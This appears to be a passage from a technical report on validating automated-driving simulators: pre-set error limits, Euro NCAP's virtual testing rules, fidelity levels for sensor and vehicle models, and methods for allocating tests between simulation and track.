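| Test conditions | Dry asphalt and daylight. The car drives at 40–41 km/h, within 5 cm of its planned line. The dummy crosses at 5 ± 0.2 km/h. |
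| Quantity | The smallest gap between the outline of the car and a box around the dummy. The error is the simulated gap minus the real one. |
| Reference instrument | Satellite positioning with motion sensors, on the car and on the dummy's platform. Before and after the session, it must match a tape-measured distance to within 5 cm. |
| Limits | With 95% confidence, the average overstatement is below 0.5 m. No single run overstates the gap by more than 1.0 m. The average understatement is below 1.0 m. Any collision that the simulator did not predict means failure. |
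| Runs | Ten valid track runs. The team simulates each one once, using the recorded starting speed and dummy movement. Nobody changes the simulator after the first track run. |
| Missing data | Someone who hasn't seen the simulated results decides whether a run is valid. The team may replace up to four invalid runs. A collision always counts, even if the recording is incomplete. With fewer than ten valid runs, the simulator isn't approved. |
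| Failure | The team doesn't use the simulator for this test. It may correct the fault and try once more, with ten new track runs. Both results stay on record. |

The tolerances for the car and the dummy come from Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), and the definition of the gap comes from Euro NCAP's *Data Acquisition And Assessment Criteria Calculation* (2026).

The team based the limits on the 1.0 m margin between the usual simulated gap and the required gap. If the errors are normally distributed with an average of 0.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.3 m, about 5% of runs will overstate the gap by more than 1.0 m. The team accepts that risk because it will test the final software on the track anyway. With ten runs, the upper confidence limit is about 0.17 m above the measured average, so the measured average has to be below 0.33 m to keep that limit under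 0.5 m. With five runs, it would have to be below 0.21 m.

The rule for missing data is strict because a collision can damage the dummy's positioning unit, so the worst runs may be the most likely to lose data. A team that dropped every incomplete run could discard the evidence against its simulator. One of the EVIDENT experts suggested a dry run of the whole process, from data collection to processing, which would reveal many such faults before they waste track time.

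The limit on retries also matters, because a simulator with a 5% chance of wrongly passing each attempt has about a 10% chance of wrongly passing at least once in two attempts and about a 40% chance in ten.

### Euro NCAP's limits for simulated crash avoidance

Euro NCAP has set common limits for everyone who wants to use simulation in its ratings of emergency braking and lane keeping. The 2026 ratings include too many test variations to drive them all for every new car. *Five lessons from the first six months of Euro NCAP 2026* (2026), by the test equipment maker AB Dynamics, reports more than 1,200, about twice as many as before.

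The limits first took effect through version 1.0 of Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025). The organisation's current list, Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance*, has version 1.1, so individual values below may have changed. The process in version 1.0, together with the July 2026 rules for frontal collisions, works like this:

1. **Qualification.** The manufacturer compares its simulator with its own track tests. It does this for each group of scenarios in which it wants to use simulation, and the tests must include specified extremes of speed and position. For crossing scenarios, the car approaches an adult pedestrian at various speeds.
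2. **Prediction.** The manufacturer predicts a colour for each test case, from green for no collision to red for a fast one. It must do so before Euro NCAP starts testing. If it uses simulation for a range of cases, it has to use it for the whole range, so it can't pick only the cases that suit its simulator.
3. **Random track tests.** For most scenarios, Euro NCAP draws three to five standard cases and two from an extended range, which varies speeds and impact positions further. A laboratory then drives them.
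4. **Comparison.** A server calculates how closely the simulated and physical data agree. At least 75% of the track tests in a group must meet the criteria, or Euro NCAP rejects the simulations for that group.
5. **Another attempt.** If the simulations don't meet the requirements, the manufacturer may be able to run them again.

For standard cases, the differences between track and simulation must stay within these limits:

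| KPI | Obstacle ahead | Turning | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision when the car starts braking | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±0.25 s |
| Time to collision when the car warns the driver | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±0.5 s |
| Remaining distance | ±1.0 m | – | – |
| Impact speed | ±1.0 m/s | ±1.0 m/s | ±1.0 m/s |

For lane keeping, the limit is 0.2 m on the distance to the edge of the lane or road. In the three groups in the table, the simulated acceleration must also score at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well two curves match.

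Several KPIs are safer than one for testing how a car brakes for an obstacle. Suppose the simulated car brakes 0.2 seconds too early, which is within the timing limit. At 50 km/h, the real car travels another 2.8 m in that time. If both cars decelerate at 9 m/s² and the simulated one stops 1 m short of the obstacle, the real one hits it at about 20 km/h, and the simulation fails the impact-speed limit.

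In the extended range, though, only the acceleration score applies. Before calculating it, the server shifts the simulated run so that braking starts at the same moment as on the track. A simulator that brakes half a second too early could therefore get a good score.

Because the KPIs allow a speed difference of 1.0 m/s (3.6 km/h), a simulation can also meet them when the simulated car stops in time but the real one hits a pedestrian at 3 km/h. Euro NCAP separately checks the predicted colour with a tolerance of 2 km/h, so the car would lose its green result in that test.

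If a Euro NCAP track test doesn't confirm the predicted result, the manufacturer may pay for two more runs, and both must succeed. This rule applies to tests without the extra variations that Euro NCAP adds to check robustness. A car that achieves its predicted result in 70% of runs would pass about 85% of the time. If one success in three runs were enough, it would pass 97% of the time.

### Where Euro NCAP's numbers come from

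Euro NCAP prints nearly all these limits in square brackets to show that they still need confirmation from more data. It doesn't derive them from a tolerated level of risk. Its November 2024 draft, *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing*, required an acceleration score of at least 0.7 in standard cases. Four months later, Euro NCAP had lowered the limit to 0.5 without giving a reason. ISO/TS 18571, the specification that defines the score, classes anything up to 0.58 as poor. The lower limit may still be sensible if small fluctuations in braking reduce the score without changing the outcome, but that would need evidence.

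The limits are hard to transfer to a full ADS, mainly because the simulations may assume perfect perception. The software receives every object within the sensors' idealised field of view with a 100% probability of existence, as soon as the physical sensors would have classified it. Such a simulation can test when the software decides to brake and how the car responds, but it can't reproduce missed detections like Apollo's. Euro NCAP doesn't accept simulation as evidence of robustness to rain, glare or unusual-looking road users, and asks for data from real driving instead.

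The simulations also influence Euro NCAP's decision less than they might influence an ADS release. A manufacturer may predict most results without providing evidence, because random track tests will check the predictions. A loose limit therefore does less harm in Euro NCAP's case than in a decision to skip physical tests.

That protection is weaker for tests that are too dangerous for routine track verification, such as head-on collisions. Manufacturers can use simulation as evidence for these tests. Head-on collisions are grouped with approaches to a stationary car, and the in-house qualification for that group uses a stationary target and speeds of up to 50 km/h. The random track tests add moving targets, but normally no oncoming ones. Euro NCAP reserves the right to test any claimed case physically, but the simulator could still be furthest outside its validity domain in the cases that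 nobody checks on a track.

### Tolerances for vehicle dynamics

Since 2016, engineers have had agreed methods for judging vehicle dynamics models, which simulate how a car moves. ISO 19364 covers steady driving in a circle. ISO 19365 covers a test of stability control in which a robot steers sharply one way and then the other, holds the wheel briefly and straightens it. ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development and testing, calls vehicle dynamics a "rare exception" among simulation models because it has documented quality criteria.

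The basic idea is to put a tolerance band around the simulated result and check whether the measurements fall inside it. Suppose a simulated car needs a steering-wheel angle of 40° to hold a certain bend, and the tolerance is 3°. The model passes at that point if the real car needs between 37° and 43°. Repeating this at higher and higher cornering forces shows where the model stops working, which a single average would hide. (The 3° is only an illustration. ISO's free summaries give neither the tolerances nor the reasons for them.)

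Both standards are for validating a simulation tool for one type of test, so that engineers can use it for variants of the car they measured. Passing a steady-cornering test is little evidence that the tool simulates emergency braking on a wet road accurately. A graph of steering angle against cornering force doesn't include time, so it can't show a delay in the steering.

Extending these tolerances to an ADS is even harder, because the tests prescribe what the driver or robot does. With an ADS in the loop, a small error in the car's motion can also change the planner's decision, and a tolerance band doesn't show how close the planner is to making a different one.

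### The Changan study

Engineers at the Chinese car maker Changan used two limits that look stricter. In *Confidence Evaluation Method for Autonomous Driving Simulation Testing*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) required a correlation above 0.8 between simulated and real signals and a timing error below 5% for the car's actions. They reported correlations above 0.95 and timing errors below 5%.

Chen and colleagues tested a motorway driver-assistance system in four scenarios, running each six times. The car had to follow a slower vehicle, respond to a stationary one after the vehicle ahead left the lane, change lanes, or move aside within its lane to pass a vehicle close to the line. The simulation ran the real planning and control software and replayed the other vehicle's recorded path. Because road, sensor and vehicle models inevitably differ from reality, they limited their conclusions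 to planning and control.

The correlations above 0.95 are averages over six runs. When the car followed a slower vehicle, three of the six correlations for its speed were below 0.95, and the lowest was 0.937. All were well above the limit of 0.8, but that limit is a weak requirement for signals that mostly rise or fall steadily.

The "timing" error is a distance error that compares the gaps to the other vehicle when the simulated and real cars start to brake or move sideways. In one following run, the real car began to slow at 86.78 m and the simulated one at 91.08 m. The error is 4.9%, just within the limit, but the simulated car had 4.3 m more room. The percentage also doesn't show the direction of the error, so a simulated car that reacts too early gets the same score as one that reacts too late.

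In one run of the passing scenario, the gaps differed by only 0.8%, although the recorded times of the manoeuvre were 1.66 seconds apart. The cars were approaching the other vehicle at about 20 km/h, or 5.6 m/s, so 1.66 seconds corresponds to roughly 9 m. Either the two clocks started at different points or the simulated car was about 9 m out of place, but the paper doesn't explain which. A constant offset of 9 m would not have reduced the correlation.

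Chen and colleagues base both limits on usual engineering practice rather than a safety margin, and readers can't tell whether they chose the limits before seeing the results. They made at least one decision after the drive. They calculated the lane-change correlation over only the first 15 seconds because the other car on the track later stopped keeping a steady speed. That is a good reason, but if they had agreed on a rule in advance, readers would know that the resulting correlation of 0.996 hadn't influenced the choice.

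For an ADS, the limits would have to cover what the study set aside, including missed objects and inaccurate vehicle models.

### ASAM's project on simulation quality

A common way of reporting simulation quality would make limits like these easier to compare. ASAM started a project on this, QSQ (Quantifying Simulation Quality), in December 2025. About 30 organisations take part, including BMW, Mercedes-Benz, several simulator companies and VTI, one of the EVIDENT partners.

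The project is developing example KPIs, a machine-readable format for quality metrics, and a way to weight those metrics for different uses. Someone testing a camera system could give more weight to image quality, and someone testing a planner could give more to the behaviour of other traffic. The participants also plan to test the format in a proof of concept.

ASAM expects authorities to use the QSQ format to set their own minimum criteria. QSQ itself won't rank simulators or set a general pass mark. Buyers could use it to compare simulators whose makers measured errors in the same way, but they would still have to work out which were good enough.

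The standard isn't ready yet. ASAM plans a public review in May 2027 and publication in July. In *Measuring the unmeasurable*, the announcement of a talk in November 2026, Khan (2026) said standardised metrics were still missing, especially for sensor simulation. Khan manages a company that takes part in QSQ.

The project will need to address the risk that a weighted score hides a failure on an essential metric. If a sensor model is scored on five equally weighted metrics and gets 0 on pedestrian detection and 1 on the other four, its overall score is 0.8. A minimum score for each essential metric would prevent high scores on the other metrics from making up for missed pedestrians.

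### Objections to fixing limits in advance

Even limits agreed beforehand can hide dangerous errors if they apply to averages or to the share of tests passed. Suppose a manufacturer uses simulation for all of Euro NCAP's crossing scenarios. The usual draw then includes 59 track tests, ten of them with a child coming out from behind parked cars. The simulator could miss its limits in all ten and still satisfy the 75% rule by meeting them in the other 49, which is 83% of the tests. The November 2024 draft made the child scenario part of the in-house qualification, but Euro NCAP now includes it there only "for monitoring purposes".

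The remedy is to agree on separate rules for the errors that matter most. In the specimen, one unpredicted collision leads to rejection, however good the average is. Euro NCAP could similarly apply its 75% rule to each scenario as well as to the group. With only five tests per scenario, that would allow at most one miss in each.

A second objection is that engineers will tune the simulator to whatever KPI they agree on. Car safety testing has the same problem. Smy, in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*, reports that Euro NCAP is expanding its real-world tests to stop manufacturers from developing safety technology purely for its criteria.

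Held-back tests are a good safeguard, and Euro NCAP's random draw is one way to provide them, but they are no longer held back once engineers have seen the results. Version 1.0 mentions new simulations after a failure but doesn't require new track tests, so a manufacturer might adjust its simulator until it matches the known results. Drawing new cases for the second attempt would prevent this but would require more track time.

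Random tests don't help much if the pass rule is lenient. With 59 tests, a simulator that falls outside its limits in 20% of all crossing cases would still pass the 75% rule about 80% of the time. Held-back tests also can't correct a poor choice of KPI, such as using correlation alone.

Early limits may indeed be guesses. In the specimen, the standard deviation of 0.3 m has to come from earlier tests or from judgement. A limit based on the spread of a few track runs, as one EVIDENT expert suggested, can also be too lenient if those runs were badly controlled. But a guess written down before testing is easier to correct than a limit somebody chooses after seeing the result, because everyone can see what the guess was and how it turned out.

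Teams should therefore be able to revise a limit, as long as they record the old value, the new value, the data and the reason. Euro NCAP puts provisional values in brackets, which is useful because readers can see which ones may change. Its published versions also show that the acceleration score fell from 0.7 to 0.5. But without the reason, outsiders can't tell whether the score changed because of better data or because too many simulators were failing.

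Suppose the team in the specimen later collects 40 more pairs of runs and finds a standard deviation of 0.15 m instead of 0.3 m. It could then raise the limit on the average overstatement from 0.5 m to 0.75 m, and still only about 5% of runs would exceed 1.0 m. The new limit should apply only to later tests, and a simulator that failed the old limit should have to meet the new one on runs that the team didn't use to set it.

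## Different levels of fidelity for different tests

Limits agreed in advance help a team judge a simulator, but the team still has to choose which models to build it from. The EVIDENT experts' second main remedy was to use different levels of fidelity for different tests, so that a team adds detail only where it could change a result.

How much detail a simulation needs depends more on what the test examines than on when it happens, though later phases of development generally need more, as the experts noted. A perception engineer needs realistic sensor data from the start, while someone checking a late change to the planner may need only a list of objects.

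### What the levels mean

Engineers often sort sensor models into three levels, though they draw the boundaries differently:

| Level | What the model computes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A list of the true positions of all objects in the sensor's field of view | Missed objects, ghosts, noise and weather |
| Medium | The same list with realistic errors added, for example a chance of missing a pedestrian that grows with distance | The physical causes of the errors, and any errors absent from the recordings used to fit the model |
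| High | The path of light or radar waves through the scene, and the signal the sensor would produce from them | Any effect or material property that the modellers left out |

High-fidelity models can be too slow for some tests. Suppose a lidar sends out a million pulses per second, and its model traces 100 rays per pulse because a real beam has some width. If the computer can trace 20 million rays per second, each second of driving takes five seconds to simulate. That is acceptable in a pure software test, but not when the car's real computer is in the loop and needs sensor data in real time. Tracing only 20 rays per pulse would make the simulation fast enough, but the model might then get the edges of thin objects wrong.

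Vehicle models also range from simple to detailed. ISO 11010-1 (2022) sorts vehicle dynamics models into classes so that engineers can match them to driving manoeuvres. The simplest models in common use treat the car as a point that speeds up and slows down. A bicycle model merges the two wheels on each axle into one. The kinematic version assumes the wheels roll exactly where they point, while the dynamic version lets the tyres slip sideways. A two-track model has all four wheels, so it can include how weight shifts from one side to the other in a bend. A multi-body model also simulates parts such as the suspension arms.

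A kinematic bicycle model is usually good enough for a truck that reverses slowly up to a loading dock, because its tyres hardly slip. It is badly wrong for a car that enters a bend with a 50 m radius at 80 km/h. Staying in that bend requires a sideways acceleration of 9.9 m/s². Tyres with a grip coefficient of 0.8 can provide only about 7.8 m/s², so the real car slides off the road, but the model still shows it following the bend.

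### Why one label is not enough

A toolchain often combines detailed models with crude ones, so no single fidelity label describes it well. A simulator with a ray-traced lidar and a kinematic car may be good for testing whether the software detects a pedestrian, but bad for testing whether the car can swerve around one. People also use the labels inconsistently. In Karadag's study, the radar model named "High Fidelity" was the less detailed of the two.

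An expert told Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad that "low, mid and high" aren't enough to describe the fidelity of suppliers' sensor models. A customer who receives a "mid-fidelity" radar model doesn't know whether it misses pedestrians behind parked cars, places them a metre too far away or fails only in rain. Each of these faults would matter for different tests.

Separate ratings are more informative. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, rate each test environment as low, medium or high on four attributes. Typical ratings look roughly like this:

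| Attribute | Pure simulation | In-the-loop test | Proving ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of people from harm | high | high | low |
| Complexity of the tests it can handle | often high | medium | limited by practical problems |
| Fidelity of the surroundings | lower | low | high |
| Fidelity of the system under test | lower | high | high |

Even these ratings are too coarse for some decisions. An in-the-loop test can combine the car's real computer with a poor model of rain, and an engineer can't tell from a "low" fidelity rating for the surroundings whether the rain is the problem. Skoglund and colleagues call their scheme preliminary and hope to replace the three levels with measured quantities.

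### Choosing models for one test

Suppose a team has a new version of its planning software and wants to test how the car brakes from 50 km/h for a pedestrian on a wet road. The team could choose its models as follows:

1. **State the decision.** The team will use the result to decide whether the new version is ready for the test track.
2. **List the effects that could change the decision.** Here they include reduced tyre grip, the delay in the brakes, late detection in rain and computing time.
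3. **Find models whose validity domains cover those effects.** A braking model validated only on dry roads is out, however detailed it is. So is a radar model that always reports every pedestrian.
4. **Take the cheapest combination that is accurate enough.** The team compares whole combinations, because errors in different models can add up.
5. **Check the choice physically.** The team drives a few of the scenarios on a wet track and compares the results.

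For the fourth step, suppose the simulated gap to the pedestrian may be off by at most 1 m. The team has two suitable radar models and two suitable vehicle models:

| Radar model | Vehicle model | Largest error in the gap | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| object list with errors | bicycle | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 m | 1 minute |
| object list with errors | multi-body | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 m | 2 minutes |
| ray tracing | bicycle | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 m | 10 minutes |
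| ray tracing | multi-body | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 m | 11 minutes |

The second combination is the fastest one within the limit. A team that simply asked for high fidelity would have chosen the last combination and run fewer than a fifth as many tests in the same time. The table is based on the assumption that errors add up, but in a closed loop they can also grow or cancel out, which is one reason for the physical check.

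In *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021) propose a systematic method of this kind that also covers the choice of test facility. In their example, they assign a test to software-in-the-loop, hardware-in-the-loop or a real test vehicle by comparing what the test requires with what each provides. They also want simulation models to be no more detailed than necessary.

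For the physical check, a team can compare several set-ups at once against recordings of a real drive. In *A Credibility Assessment Approach for Scenario-Based Virtual Testing of Automated Driving Functions*, Stadler, Montanari and colleagues (2022) recreate a recorded drive in simulation and use several metrics to score how similarly the real and simulated cars behave. If the 2-minute combination scored about as well as the 11-minute one, that would support using it for similar scenarios.

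### Contracts that software can check

A team with thousands of tests can't follow this procedure by hand. Braun and colleagues proposed in 2024 that software should do much of the matching between models and tests. Each model would come with a machine-readable contract. Its assumption *A* states the conditions under which the model is valid, and its guarantee *G* states how accurate the model is under those conditions. Each test would have a contract too, with its operating conditions as the assumption and its required accuracy as the guarantee.

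The software combines the contracts of the chosen models into one contract for the whole set-up. The set-up is suitable if

A_test ⊆ A_set-up  and  G_set-up ⊆ G_test

The set-up must be valid in every condition in the test, and its guaranteed accuracy must be at least as good as the test requires. In the wet-road example, a braking model that assumes dry asphalt fails the first requirement, and the combination with a largest error of 1.2 m fails the second. If several set-ups are suitable, the software can pick the one that needs the least computing, such as a bicycle model instead of a multi-body model.

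The same calculation can also set the error limit for a missing model. Suppose the team has the radar model with a largest error of 0.6 m, but no suitable vehicle model. To keep the total error within 1 m, the vehicle model may add at most 0.4 m on wet asphalt at 50 km/h. The team could send a supplier that limit, which would be a much better specification than "mid fidelity", and the supplier could meet it without revealing how the model works.

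The quality of a contract depends on the knowledge used to write it. Braun and colleagues assume that the behaviour of the combined models follows from their individual contracts, but acknowledge that this isn't always true. For example, a network delay between two computers isn't part of either model. Someone also has to specify how the errors combine, which becomes difficult in a large simulation, and components based on machine learning would need probabilistic contracts. It is still unclear how to obtain guarantees that outsiders would believe. In 2024 the proposal was a concept with a small abstract example, and Braun and colleagues left testing it on real models to future work.

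### How SUNRISE allocates tests

The European research project SUNRISE developed a safety assurance framework that covers everything from collecting scenarios to deciding whether a system is ready. *SUNRISE* (Zhang, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) describes how the framework turns stored scenarios into concrete tests and allocates them to virtual, proving-ground or real-world environments. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) recommends the usual division of labour, with virtual tests covering large numbers of scenarios quickly and safely, and physical tests validating and complementing the virtual ones.

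In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe three properties of a scenario that can guide where to test it. The first is completeness, since a simulator can't run a scenario that lacks a speed or a road shape. The second is complexity, since a test track may not be able to stage ten road users at once. The third is criticality, or how dangerous the scenario is. They suggest that highly critical scenarios may be better suited to simulation, where nobody can get hurt.

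Running dangerous scenarios in simulation instead of on a track protects the testers, but simulation may be least reliable for those scenarios. When Sorokin and colleagues compared plain and detailed simulators, the results mostly matched in harmless scenarios and differed in dangerous ones. A team that can't stage a dangerous scenario on a track should at least stage a milder version, or use dummies, to check the simulator near the point where the car starts to fail.

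Skoglund and colleagues automated part of the allocation of tests to facilities in a case study of a truck that reverses up to a loading dock while a camera on the building checks that nobody is in the way. Their software compares a description of each test with a description of what each facility can do. These descriptions can contain about 300 elements, such as the type of site and the height of the sun.

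A list of features isn't enough to choose a simulator, as tests with low sun show. The simulator CARLA lets users set the sun's direction and height, but it didn't reliably reproduce glare, which depends on the real camera's lens and coatings. A simple comparison of features would still accept CARLA for a test with low sun. The researchers therefore added a rule that lowers CARLA's rating when the sun is at most 10° above the horizon and within 10° of one particular direction. With that rule, the software rejected CARLA for the test and accepted a physical set-up with a model truck. This result depended on someone knowing about glare and writing the rule.

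Much the same team then applied the whole framework to the docking truck in *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice* (2025). They planned to run ordinary cases in simulation and difficult ones physically, and to reallocate tests if gaps appeared. In one series, they simulated 200 starting positions and tested 17 with a 1:14 scale truck, one in the centre of the starting area and 16 at its corners. The simulated and physical paths were similar overall but differed in how far the trailer strayed in the turn.

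The simulated truck also made larger errors in where it stopped along its path, which the researchers suggest may be because it had the momentum of a full-size truck. If so, the simulation may be the better guide to stopping distance, even though only the model truck was tested physically. The model truck may be the better guide to glare, but the demonstration didn't include object detection, so it doesn't show how much glare would have changed the results.

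### From 10,000 simulations to 20 track tests

A team can also use several levels of fidelity in sequence, with each level selecting scenarios for the next. Suppose it runs 10,000 pedestrian scenarios in a low-fidelity simulator that gives the planner a perfect object list. The car must stay at least 0.5 m from the pedestrian. With the error band from the earlier pedestrian example, any simulated gap from 0.3 m to 1.1 m is inconclusive.

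Suppose 9,500 scenarios are clear passes, 100 are clear failures and 400 fall within the band. The team reruns those 400 in a detailed simulator and tests 20 of them on the track. It could choose the 20 to represent different kinds of behaviour, as Fremont and colleagues did, rather than 20 nearly identical close passes.

The time saved by the two-stage approach depends mainly on the speed of the plain simulator. In the lane-change searches by Sorokin and colleagues, a test took about 80 seconds in the plain simulator and 320 seconds in the detailed one. At those speeds, running all 10,000 scenarios in detail would take 37 days, while the two-stage approach would take about 11. In their emergency-braking searches, the tests took 16 and 30 seconds, so the two-stage approach would save only about 42% of the time.

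A serious weakness of this approach is that it can miss failures the low-fidelity simulator doesn't model. Suppose that in 95 of the 9,500 clear passes, low sun would blind the real car's camera and the car would hit the pedestrian. The low-fidelity simulator has no camera, so it shows a comfortable gap in all 95. These results fall outside the error band, so the team doesn't repeat the tests in the detailed simulator or on the track. The error band doesn't account for the camera failure because the team measured the band in conditions where the camera worked.

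*Scenario-based Validation for Autonomous Vehicles with Different Fidelity Levels* provides evidence that this happens in practice. Malayjerdi, Kaljavesi and colleagues (2023) ran 15,000 simulations of a driverless shuttle already in operation, using simulators of different fidelity. The low-fidelity simulations were faster and easier to run, but they missed details that caused errors in more realistic ones. When the researchers used low-fidelity simulation to improve the shuttle's performance, the improvements carried over only partly to high-fidelity simulation.

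Truong and colleagues, who tested their robots physically, had better results with simple simulation. The shuttle study used realistic simulation as its reference, so it doesn't show how the shuttle would have performed on the road.

### Promoting some passes at random

The team can partly address the blind spot by rerunning some of the apparently safe scenarios as well. If it picks 200 of the 9,500 clear passes at random, it can expect to include two of the 95 hidden failures and has an 87% chance of including at least one. If only one clear pass in 1,000 is a hidden failure, that chance falls to about 18%. If all 200 are safe, the team can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 140 of the 9,500 are hidden failures.

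In a similar check, Sorokin and colleagues used the detailed simulator to rerun a sample of scenarios that had passed in the plain one. In emergency braking, 20% of the sampled passes became failures, and in lane changes, 16% did. Their search targeted dangerous scenarios, so the share would probably be lower among ordinary ones. Still, these rates are far too high for a team to skip further tests after a pass in the plain simulator.

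Random promotion works only if the next level includes the missing effect. If the detailed simulator doesn't reproduce glare either, all 200 reruns will pass, and the failures will show up only on the track. The team could reserve five of its 20 track tests for randomly chosen passes, but there would be only a 5% chance that these included any of the 95 failures.

Choosing by condition works much better when the team suspects what is missing. Suppose 475 of the clear passes take place in low sun and include all 95 hidden failures. Five track tests drawn at random from those 475 have a 67% chance of including at least one hidden failure. The team has good reason to look there because low sun is on its list of effects that the low-fidelity simulator omits. It should still promote some scenarios at random, because the list may be incomplete.

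### Letting software choose the simulator

Sorokin and colleagues' search method, SimFusion, replaces the fixed error band with a prediction. They first ran 592 scenarios in both a plain and a detailed simulator, then trained a program to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two would agree. During the search, SimFusion uses the plain simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, and the detailed one otherwise. It then combines and alters the most dangerous scenarios to create new ones, and repeats the process.

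They compared it with three other searches that had the same amount of time. One of these used a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts how dangerous a scenario will be. It ran the detailed simulator only when the prediction was too uncertain to tell a pass from a failure. The table gives the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed:

| Search method | Emergency braking | Cut-in | Lane change |
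|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Surrogate | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. It also found a wider range of failures.

Most of this gain seems to come from mixing the two simulators, rather than from the learned prediction that Sorokin and colleagues credit. In lane changes, SimFusion found 22% more failures than a version that chose between the simulators at random. The random version must have found about 36 failures, still more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone.

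The comparison also leaves out the time spent collecting training data, which was 7.4 hours for the braking and cut-in tests. Each braking search lasted three hours. A team that searched only once could spend that time on detailed simulation instead and might find about as many failures. SimFusion makes more sense for a team that reuses the prediction many times, although changes to the driving software could make the prediction outdated.

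Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. It reports that the plain simulator caught 11.3% of the detailed simulator's failures for Autoware Mini and 25.4% for FrenetiX. But the numbers behind each percentage match the other system's agreement rate, so the labels are probably swapped. These numbers also imply that false alarms outnumbered missed failures, while the text states the opposite. If the text is right, the plain simulator caught even fewer failures, 6.5% and 9.3%. Either way, it missed about three quarters of them or more.

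An 80% threshold suits a search for faults, because a wrong prediction means the team misses one failure among many. A decision to skip a track test needs a stricter threshold, because a team might tolerate only a 1% chance of a wrong pass. Zhao and colleagues list how simulation fidelity affects safety claims among the questions that still need a statistical foundation. SimFusion doesn't answer this question, because it models only where two simulators disagree. If both leave out glare, both will show the car as safe in low sun, and SimFusion will choose the one that needs less computing power.
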